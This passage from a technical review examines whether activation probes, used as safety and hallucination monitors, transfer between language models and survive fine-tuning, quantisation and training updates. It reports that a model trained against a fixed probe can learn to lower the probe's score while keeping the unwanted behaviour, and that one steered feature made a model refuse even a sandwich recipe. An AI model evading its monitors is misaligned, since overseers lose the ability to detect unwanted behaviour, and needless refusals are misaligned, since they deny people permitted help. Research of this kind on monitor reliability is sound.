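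Another limitation of the failed transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, described earlier, is that the smaller model may have had nothing useful to send. The larger model answered only 8.8% of Zhang and Xin's 396 questions correctly by itself, and 8.3% when the smaller model passed on the relevant context in words.

Replacing the larger model's activations with converted ones lowered its accuracy to 0.3%. The converted activations were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Activations converted from the wrong question gave similar accuracy, 0.5% to 0.6%. The high cosine similarity between converted and real activations is hard to interpret without the same measurement for mismatched texts, because activations that share a large component can all have high cosine similarity to one another.

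### Are models becoming more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model measure the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways. If models are converging, sharing probes should get easier over time.

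Their main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten images most similar to it according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this test can detect only broad agreement. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because it is the only other car. In a large collection, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection.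 So the two kinds of model agree on general categories but not on the finer distinctions within them.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the improvement with stronger language models levels off. Recent models no longer follow the earlier trend when ranked by their scores on reasoning tests.

Koepke and colleagues mainly criticize claims about images and text, and they could be right about images without creating a problem for probes shared between language models. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the larger collections. Six language models also ordered captions within a single image category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

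However, Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much weaker agreement among 16 language models. They ranked all pairs of web texts by their distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The average correlation between two models was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but only 0.10 for the closest neighbours (0.5% of the collection). Some drop is unsurprising, because the distances between close neighbours vary less, so noise has more influence. The 16 models range from older text encoders and GPT-2 to recent Llama and Qwen models, which may be why they agree less than Koepke and colleagues' six.

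Wu and Khosla then altered the texts for only one model in each pair. Adding or removing a negation lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, but swapping the roles in a sentence, from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. Linear maps fitted on the original texts gave the same pattern. The agreement between models therefore depends mostly on which words these sentences contain. This makes it weak evidence that a probe for who is threatening whom would transfer, even if a probe for violent language would transfer well.

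### Why a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a working probe

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most common measures of similarity between models. Let Z_A and Z_B contain two models' activations for the same texts, with one row per text and each column's average subtracted. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖Z_AᵀZ_B‖² / (‖Z_AᵀZ_A‖ · ‖Z_BᵀZ_B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling, and 0 if no coordinate of one model is correlated with any coordinate of the other. It works for models of different widths and requires no fitted map.

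A probe may fail to transfer between two models even when their CKA is high, and may transfer when it is low. In this example, model A's second coordinate encodes the concept.

| Text | Concept | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| 2 | absent | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| 3 | present | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, 10) |
| 4 | absent | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, −10) |

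The CKA between A and B is 0.9999, because their first coordinates are identical and account for nearly all the variance. But no linear probe on B can separate texts 1 and 3 from texts 2 and 4, so no linear map can make A's probe work on B. The CKA between A and C is 0.02, yet multiplying C's first coordinate by 10 and dividing its second by 10 gives A's activations exactly, so every linear probe on A works equally well on C after this rescaling.

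CKA misses the problem with B because it gives the most weight to directions with the most variance. A's first coordinate has 100 times the variance of its second, so it gets 10,000 times the weight in this comparison. CKA also misses the easy conversion from C because its score changes under unequal stretching, though not under rotation, and a fitted map can correct that stretching.

Similarity can also be a poor guide to transfer in real models. Before fitting any maps, Gabriel and colleagues checked how often two models gave a text the same nearest neighbour. The four pairs that included Mamba had the lowest agreement of the ten, but the best linear map was for one of these pairs. Ranking pairs by agreement would therefore have put a good candidate near the bottom.

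Similarity scores also depend on which texts are used. Gabriel and colleagues measured how similarly the models arranged ten categories of text and found an average correlation of 0.91. Removing code and non-English text, which every model places far from everything else, lowered the average to 0.81. Shuffling the category labels still gave an average of 0.63, which means much of the apparent agreement was unrelated to the categories.

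CKA values are hard to compare between studies because their methods differ. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports values of 0.61 to 0.84 on matching sentences for the last layers of five independently built models, each trained mainly on a different language. The small experiment with Gemma and Qwen found at most 0.22 between families, but it used different texts, compared many layers, and used a version of CKA that corrects an upward bias in the standard formula. The gap therefore doesn't show that the first group of models is more alike. Koepke and colleagues discuss a 2026 analysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who found that CKA is sensitive to network size. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that models' overall arrangements of inputs are converging.

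Even a better similarity score may not predict which probes will transfer, as Bakker and Louizos found when they compared the distances among anchors. A screen like Kim and colleagues' can show which models to try first, but checking a particular probe still requires running some labelled texts through the new model.

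## Does a shared probe read the model's own state or only the text?

Most methods for sharing a probe try to give the same text nearly the same vector in every model, so the probe's score for that text barely depends on the model. This suits a toxicity detector, but it is a problem for a detector that should warn when one particular model is about to make a mistake.

### Text properties and model properties

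A text property is a concept whose label depends only on the text, such as topic, sentiment or toxicity. A model property is a concept whose label depends on what a particular model knows or does, such as whether its answer will be wrong or whether it will refuse. Suppose two models read the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Model A then answers Canberra, and model B answers Sydney.

| Label for the question | Model A | Model B |
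|---|---|---|
| Is about geography | yes | yes |
| Is toxic | no | no |
| This model will answer wrongly | no | yes |

Both models can share one set of labels for the first two concepts, but the third needs a separate label for each model. A detector that gives both models the same score for the third concept must be wrong about one of them.

The same concept can change from a property of the model to a property of the text once the model has answered. After model B writes "Sydney", anyone who knows the capital can tell from the question and answer that the model is wrong. Whether an error is a model property therefore depends on when the probe reads the activations.

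### What alignment does to the model-specific part

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) splits an activation into a public part, which holds features of the question that any model can pick up, and a private part, which holds signs of whether this model will be right, such as whether it managed to recall a fact. Applied to a shared space, the idea gives

z_m(x) = s(x) + λp_m(x)

Here z_m(x) is model m's shared vector for text x, s(x) is common to all models, p_m(x) is specific to model m, and λ is the scale at which the specific part enters the shared space. The squared distance between two models' vectors for the same text is

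‖z_A − z_B‖² = λ²‖p_A − p_B‖²

A loss that pulls matched vectors together penalises only the part specific to each vector, because the part they have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Universal Activation Bus uses such losses, but it also has a self-reconstruction loss, which encourages keeping the specific part.

In a simple case, training can bring two models' codes closer together while letting each decoder recover its own model's activation. Suppose the shared part is s = (2, 0), the model-specific parts are p_A = (0, 1) and p_B = (0, −1), and each model's code is s + λp. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the squared distance between the codes from 4 to 0.04, but each decoder can still recover its model's activation exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10. Alignment may therefore shrink the model-specific part without erasing it.

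Shrinking a direction still makes it harder for a probe to use. To use the second coordinate as before, the probe needs a weight ten times as large, and the usual penalty on squared weights makes the penalty for that weight a hundred times as large. Kim and colleagues scale each shared vector to length 1 but don't standardise its coordinates before training their probes, so nothing restores a direction that alignment has shrunk.

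Cross-reconstruction adds a further difficulty because, in the example, B's decoder would turn A's second coordinate into 1, when the right value for B is −1. Training could avoid this error by putting what is specific to each model in separate coordinates that the other model's decoder ignores. The signals that A is unsure and that B is unsure would then lie in different directions, and there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on both to work on a third model.

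The bus's reconstructions suggest that much of the model-specific part of the activations survives in the shared vectors in some form. A linear map from Llama predicted only 37% to 41% of the variance in the other three source models, but the bus recovers 98% to 99% of their variance from their own shared vectors. This comparison is rough because the two measurements use different normalisations. The variance that the map doesn't predict may also have little to do with a model's knowledge, since some of it could be noise or a side effect of tokenization.

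Two comparisons would show whether a shared probe for a given concept reads the model's own state or only the text. The first is to train one probe for a model property on a model's raw activations and another on its shared vectors, and measure how much accuracy the conversion loses. The second is to give the shared-vector probe another model's shared vectors for the same texts. If it still predicted the first model's labels just as accurately, the information specific to the first model was not contributing to its accuracy.

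### How far can a text-only classifier get?

We can't tell from the bus's own probe results whether a shared probe reads the model's own state or only the text, because the text determines the labels on all nine axes. That includes the "refusal" and sycophancy axes, despite their names. The "refusal" axis separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them, and the sycophancy labels don't depend on whether the model gives in to the user.

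Kim and colleagues trained one classifier on the raw text, using TF-IDF features, which count words and word pairs and give more weight to rare ones. It picked the right axis 79.6% of the time, compared with at least 94.4% for the shared probe. The gap probably overstates what activations add, because the text classifier seems to have had 60 training texts per axis, while the shared probe had 100, with activations from four models for each text. TF-IDF also doesn't capture synonyms or most word order, so a better representation of the text might close the gap without any information about the model. The separate yes-or-no probes have no text baseline.

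Other studies use stronger baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, compares its probes with four baselines: short character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average of the text's input embeddings before the first layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tests whether activations predict later events in a story, and compares them with 3,072-dimensional embeddings from a separate model, computed on text that stops at the same character as the activation. The paper notes that even beating these baselines wouldn't prove that the information is missing from the text.

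The text baseline should also include everything the model has read or written so far. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene were only modestly better than a TF-IDF classifier before the model reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier used only the prompt. The model's written reasoning may have already revealed the decision, and a classifier that also used that reasoning might have matched the probes.

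A probe that outperforms a text baseline may still add little to what can be measured from the model's output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a TF-IDF text baseline, but only 0.033 higher (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141) than that of a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. The probe may therefore have detected little more than uncertainty, which anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can measure without an adapter.

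### One model can detect another's hallucinations

A detector that works without access to the model that wrote a response can't be reading that model's state. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes such a detector. A second model, the observer, reads source passages, a question and a finished response. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the response, and it predicts whether the response contains anything the passages don't support.

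They trained it on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset with human annotations, and tested it on 2,700 others. Six models had written the responses, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. With four observers (Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B), the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one writer's responses out of the training data changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

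Response length explains little of the best probe's AUROC of 0.894. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 when only responses of similar length were compared. Differences between the models that wrote the responses matter more. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 56%, so a detector can score higher by recognising which responses look like Mistral's. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the best probe's average AUROC fell to 0.857.

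The method works because the text alone determines whether the passages support a finished response. Reading the observer's activations is still useful. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same observers directly whether the response was unsupported, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728, though they tried just one prompt.

This makes shared hallucination detectors harder to interpret. ACT-ViT's labels mark whether a finished answer is correct, and it reads activations from the answer's tokens, so it could do well partly by judging the answer as an observer would. Running an observer on the same answers would show how much the writer's own activations add. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test a probe on the writer's activations for the same responses, so their study doesn't show how much the observer misses.

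### Beating the text isn't proof of a private state

The importance of a step in a chain of reasoning is closer to a property of the model. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, took correct maths solutions from five models. They deleted steps and checked whether the model that wrote the solution could still reach the answer, so each model had its own labels for removable and important steps.

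Probes on the writer's activations distinguished the two kinds of step 80% to 83% of the time on the larger of two datasets, where chance is 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong commercial model, reached at most 60% when it judged the steps from the text. Classifiers on TF-IDF features and sentence embeddings also did worse than the probes.

Nikankin and colleagues then ran each model's solutions through the other models and trained new probes on those models' activations. The new probes predicted the labels of the model that wrote the solution about as well as probes on that model's own activations did. The earlier results therefore aren't good evidence that the probes read something private to the model that wrote the solution. The information was available to any of these models that read the solution, even though the text baselines couldn't extract it. A second language model reading the same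 text is a much better control than TF-IDF.

The accuracies may all be somewhat too high. The researchers appear to have split the data by step, so steps from one solution could end up in both the training and test sets. Even a model with random weights gave above-chance accuracy.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another without retraining. They fitted linear maps between the models' second-to-last layers, then applied each model's probe to the other models' converted activations.

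| Activations and probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 77–83% |
| From two DeepSeek models | 65–70% |
| From a DeepSeek model and OLMo-3-7B | 60–67% |
| From GPT-OSS-20B and any other model | 50–62% |

The three DeepSeek models are all Qwen models trained on outputs from the same larger model, so it isn't surprising that they share more. The converted activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to the real ones, but this similarity was again a poor predictor of whether the probe would work.

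Nikankin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the loss, that the models may represent importance differently or that the maps may miss the directions the probes use. The difference in solutions could also be responsible. Each probe was trained on one model's solutions and then seems to have been tested on another's, and OLMo's solutions average 191 steps while the other models' average 96 to 109. Applying each probe to its own model's activations on the other model's solutions, with no map, would show how much of the loss comes from the change of text.

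### Shortcuts transfer too

A probe that has learned a shortcut in the text can transfer very well between models. RAGTruth, for example, mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and turning structured data about businesses into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the structured-data task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that flags every response to the structured-data task as a hallucination and flags nothing else. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712 on Llama-2-7B's responses, while three published detectors that use the model's internal states scored 0.704 to 0.746. The structured-data prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on Llama's activations identified them perfectly.

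The detectors also failed on new data. A logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations scored 0.795 on RAGTruth and 0.514 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. More complex detectors scored 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD. Part of the drop could come from the labels, because people annotated RAGTruth while a language model judged the SQuAD answers.

Aligning models does not remove such a shortcut, because the JSON is in the text and so belongs to the common part that alignment preserves. A shared probe that had learned only to detect JSON would score well on every model connected to it, and its creators might take this as proof that the models represent hallucination alike. A probe that transfers well between models therefore still needs to be tested on new data.

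The observer probes don't depend entirely on this shortcut, although they were trained on the same dataset. Within single tasks, they scored 0.770 to 0.880. Without retraining, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. They may generalise better than the probes of Dubanowska and colleagues because they average over the whole response instead of reading its last token, or because they were trained on six models' responses, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

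### What is specific to one model?

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one list of features for both. As with SharedSAE, training favours features the models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) confirmed this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, using synthetic data with known concepts. Their crosscoders learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. They then changed the design to reserve some features for each model.

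In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, one of Qwen's reserved features controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, but steering Llama with it had almost no effect. One of Llama's reserved features promoted claims of American superiority. In a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, a GPT-OSS-20B feature controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

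Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American feature appeared in only two of three training runs of the main design. A feature's absence from a model also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direction that works like Qwen's, and Llama can presumably still recognise party propaganda when it reads it. A shared probe might therefore detect in both models that a question is about Tiananmen Square, but miss that Qwen is about to censor its answer.

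### Testing where the models disagree

Models often fail on the same questions, so a text-only detector that can judge how hard each question is can predict a model's errors well without knowing anything about that model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a language model to predict whether many models' answers were correct, and it predicted other models' correctness no worse than its own.

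| Questions | Model A | Model B | Detector's error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | right | right | 0 |
| 200 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 100 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 100 | wrong | right | 0.5 |

Pairing each of model A's 300 wrong answers with each of its 700 right answers gives 210,000 pairs. The detector ranks 200,000 of them correctly and ties on the other 10,000, so its AUROC is 0.976. On the 200 questions where the models disagree, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

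The decisive test scores the shared probe only on inputs where the models behave differently, such as questions that one model answers correctly and the other gets wrong. The probe should read the activations before either model starts to answer, so that both have seen exactly the same text. The test checks, for each question, whether the model that goes on to be wrong gets the higher error score. A detector that uses only the text always gives both models the same score. The same design works for refusals, using requests that one model refuses and the other answers.

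The text-only baseline also needs the model's name as an input. If A is better at history and B at chemistry, a classifier given the question and the model's name can predict many of the disagreements without using activations. A shared probe could do the same if small differences in the shared vectors reveal which model they came from.

The comparison also needs a probe trained on each model's raw activations. If this per-model probe beats the text baseline and the shared probe doesn't, the conversion either lost the model's own signal or put it in a form the shared probe doesn't use. If neither probe beats the baseline, these results give no evidence of a signal beyond the text that the conversion could have lost.

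The anchored trivia probes from Bakker and Louizos have come close to passing such a test. Probes for the true option failed on Llama-3.2-3B, which often answered incorrectly, but probes for the option a model was about to choose transferred almost perfectly. A probe that identified the true option from the text alone should have worked as well on Llama-3.2-3B as on any other model, so the transferred probes must have been reading something about Llama's own choice.

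This shows that a shared format can preserve a model property, but the result may not carry over to the bus, because the anchor method has no loss that pulls different models' vectors together. A choice the model is about to write down is probably among the easiest private states to read, since the activations have to determine the next token. A model's doubt about a fact may be harder to read.

Kim and colleagues haven't run the disagreement test on the bus, but it wouldn't require training any new adapters. It needs new probes trained on the existing shared vectors and the connected models' answers to one set of questions. The number of disagreements determines how small an effect the test can detect. The standard error of the share of questions ranked correctly is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 disagreements and about 1.6 with 1,000.

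## Does a probe keep working after its model is fine-tuned?

Reuse is easiest when the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples such as conversations or refusals. The fine-tuned model keeps the original's width and layers and almost always its tokenizer, and most of its weights barely change. Each coordinate of its activations still means roughly what it did before, so the old probe runs without an adapter, a map or reference examples. But it may give wrong answers, in which case researchers call it stale.

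### Instruction-tuned and distilled successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested four base models, each with two fine-tuned successors. One is the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

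Tsatsos trained a logistic regression probe on each base model using XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the unchanged probe to both of that model's successors. The rotation in the table is the angle between the difference-of-means vectors for safe and unsafe prompts in the base model and in the successor.

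| Base model | AUROC on base | Change on distilled | Rotation | Change on instruction-tuned | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

On 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

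These figures slightly overstate how well the old probes transfer, because the successors are easier to probe than the base models. A probe trained on the successor beat the transferred one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. XSTest is also small (450 prompts), and the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of up to 0.045.

### How a direction can rotate without hurting the probe

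In the earlier two-dimensional example, rotating all the activations by 90 degrees reduced a perfect probe to chance accuracy. Fine-tuning rotates the safety direction much less, and the angle doesn't determine how much accuracy the probe loses.

Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the old probe reads only the first coordinate.

| | Centre of unsafe prompts | Centre of safe prompts | Rotation | Gap the old probe sees | Full gap |
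|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | – | 2 | 2 |
| Successor A | (0.86, 0.51) | (−0.86, −0.51) | 31° | 1.72 | 2 |
| Successor B | (1, 0.6) | (−1, −0.6) | 31° | 2 | 2.33 |

Successor A turns the line between the clouds. Successor B keeps the old difference and adds a new one in a direction the old probe doesn't measure. The old probe measures 86% (the cosine of 31°) of the full gap in both, but it does worse than it did on the base model only in A. Tsatsos's successors look more like B, because new probes on them scored higher than the base models' own probes in all eight cases.

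AUROC also makes a lost gap look small. If the clouds' centres are d standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to d = 2.09. A 35-degree angle removes 18% of that, which still leaves an AUROC of 0.886. On the distilled Llama, the new probe scored 0.930 and the old one 0.897.

On all four distilled models, the old probes kept more of the gap than the cosine predicts (88% to 98%, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%). This can happen if prompts vary a lot along the new direction for reasons unrelated to safety, because a new probe then gains little from using that direction. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference between the actual and predicted shares.

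Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos tested 38 of these control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

### Updates that make probes stale

Duan (2026) got much less reassuring results in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan trained probes for four concepts at six layers of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them to the models after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them, or QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on a model quantised to 4 bits.

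| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

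The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning makes sense, because fine-tuning is meant to change what the model computes and quantisation is not. In most cases, fine-tuning changed how the model represented the concept but did not erase it. Across 42 tests, retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

The damage varied widely by concept. Probes for personal information in a prompt did worst, with a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of all tests. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 such drops in the study, so fine-tuning must have caused one in at least 82% of its tests on these probes. The corresponding share is 50% to 54% for harmful requests and at most 12% for XSTest prompts. (Duan calls the XSTest probe "refusal-compliance", but its labels mark whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it.)

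Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information, which could explain some of the damage to those probes, but not most of it. Even if every probe failed under those two conditions, about three-quarters must have failed under the other five.

QLoRA clearly damages probes more than 4-bit quantisation alone does. It is less clear whether QLoRA is worse than ordinary LoRA, because Duan's QLoRA results cover only safety training, while the LoRA results are averaged over safety, privacy and general training.

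### Refusal training on a few hundred examples

Bakker and Louizos trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA and QLoRA to refuse harmful requests. Both methods used the same data, with only 256 or 512 examples. They compared ordinary probes with two kinds of anchored probe, which read an activation's angles to reference texts. One read six layers together, and the other one layer at a time. Each cell gives the change in AUROC after 256 and 512 examples.

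| Model and update | Ordinary, one layer | Anchored, six layers together | Anchored, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −0.097, −0.080 | −0.033, −0.036 | −0.068, −0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −0.093, −0.098 | −0.042, −0.033 | −0.074, −0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −0.081, −0.051 | −0.003, −0.004 | −0.130, −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −0.048, −0.058 | −0.001, −0.012 | −0.067, −0.075 |

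QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA here, so the main risk seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than combining it with quantisation. Quantisation alone lowered the ordinary probes' scores by at most 0.003 on the 7B model, but by 0.023 to 0.036 on the 3B model.

The anchored probes that read six layers together held up best. This may be because they read several layers rather than because they are anchored, since single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

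These results use the anchors' activations from before the update. Running the anchors through the updated model, as one does when connecting an unrelated model, mostly didn't help the six-layer probes. After 512 examples on the 3B model, it raised the loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06.

### Why the results differ

Tsatsos's probes lost at most 0.015 after distillation on 800,000 examples, while Bakker and Louizos's ordinary probes lost up to 0.098 after fine-tuning on only 512. The amount of fine-tuning data therefore poorly predicts how much a probe loses.

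The position the probe reads may matter more. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, where the model is about to start its reply, and refusal training changes what the model does at that point. Tsatsos instead averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, averaged over the whole prompt, and their probes' AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in 18 tests on public model updates. When Duan compared probes on the model's response with probes on the prompt, the response probes lost 0.082 and the prompt probes lost 0.030. Probes seem more likely to keep working after fine-tuning the less they depend on the reply, but this evidence is only suggestive because the studies used different models and data.

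The type of fine-tuning also differs. Developers train chat models on a broad mixture of tasks, but Bakker and Louizos trained theirs only to refuse harmful requests. Two of Duan's three LoRA adapters were similarly narrow (one for safety, one for removing personal information). Shire and Kim found that safety training changed a probe's false-alarm rate more than the same amount of general instruction training did.

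Whether a probe keeps working also depends on the concept it reads. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied truthfulness probes trained on the base Llama-3.1-8B to two fine-tuned versions of the model. On six datasets, the base model's probe was within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a probe trained on the fine-tuned model, and it was more accurate in 8 of 12 comparisons.

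The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had little effect on the instruction-tuned model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the instruction-tuned model's own direction cut them to 1%. This is a steering test, which is harder to pass than a probe test. Still, the base model refused only 21% of these requests, so fine-tuning had to create most of the behaviour. A probe trained on the base model is more likely to keep working for a concept the base model already represents, such as whether a request is harmful.

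Personal information is an exception to that rule, because it is also in the text but its probes were the most fragile. Duan suggests that such narrow details may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. XSTest probes don't always hold up either. Their median loss over all updates was 0.005 in Duan's study, but their mean loss was 0.048 to 0.081 in Bakker and Louizos's study on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The training data differed, and a few badly damaged layers can raise the mean without much effect on the median.

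### Probes carried across training checkpoints

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested whether probes keep working during pretraining, which takes much longer than fine-tuning. They used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. Their probe uses a model's activations on a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, so developers can track progress without generating answers. The probe is a small transformer that reads every layer. A linear version averaged an AUROC of only 0.58 even on the checkpoint it was trained on.

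On OLMo-3-7B, a probe trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 scored 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. A probe from step 1.4 million scored 0.778 on the final checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.786 for a probe trained on the final checkpoint itself.

Some of this stability may come from the questions, since hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. The study has no text-only baseline to rule this out. When Liu and colleagues added noise to OLMo's weights, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. A probe that mostly measured how hard the questions were would make this kind of error.

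The first round of fine-tuning after pretraining seems to affect probes most. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which probes kept their rankings but their thresholds drifted, with updates to the base model causing more drift than later ones. Shire and Kim's own results for OLMo-2-7B agree. Supervised fine-tuning raised a probe's false-alarm rate almost sixfold, although the prompt format changed at the same time. The next two stages each raised it by about 5%.

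The effect of reinforcement learning depends on how much it changes the model. Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as those models, and AUROC changed by at most 0.002. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), however, reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered an old probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. Retrained probes scored 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss.

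*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model against a fixed probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model can learn to lower the probe's score while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

### The threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags about 9% of harmless prompts. Harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

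Shire and Kim measured this with real models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then kept it fixed. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1% to 15% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% to about 0.06% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

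The second failure is probably more dangerous, because users complain about false alarms but nobody sees the harmful prompts that a probe misses.

A simple check can find most of these failures without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimated the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores on them. Across all layers in their first group of tests, the check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and it cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the failures.

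### What to do after an update

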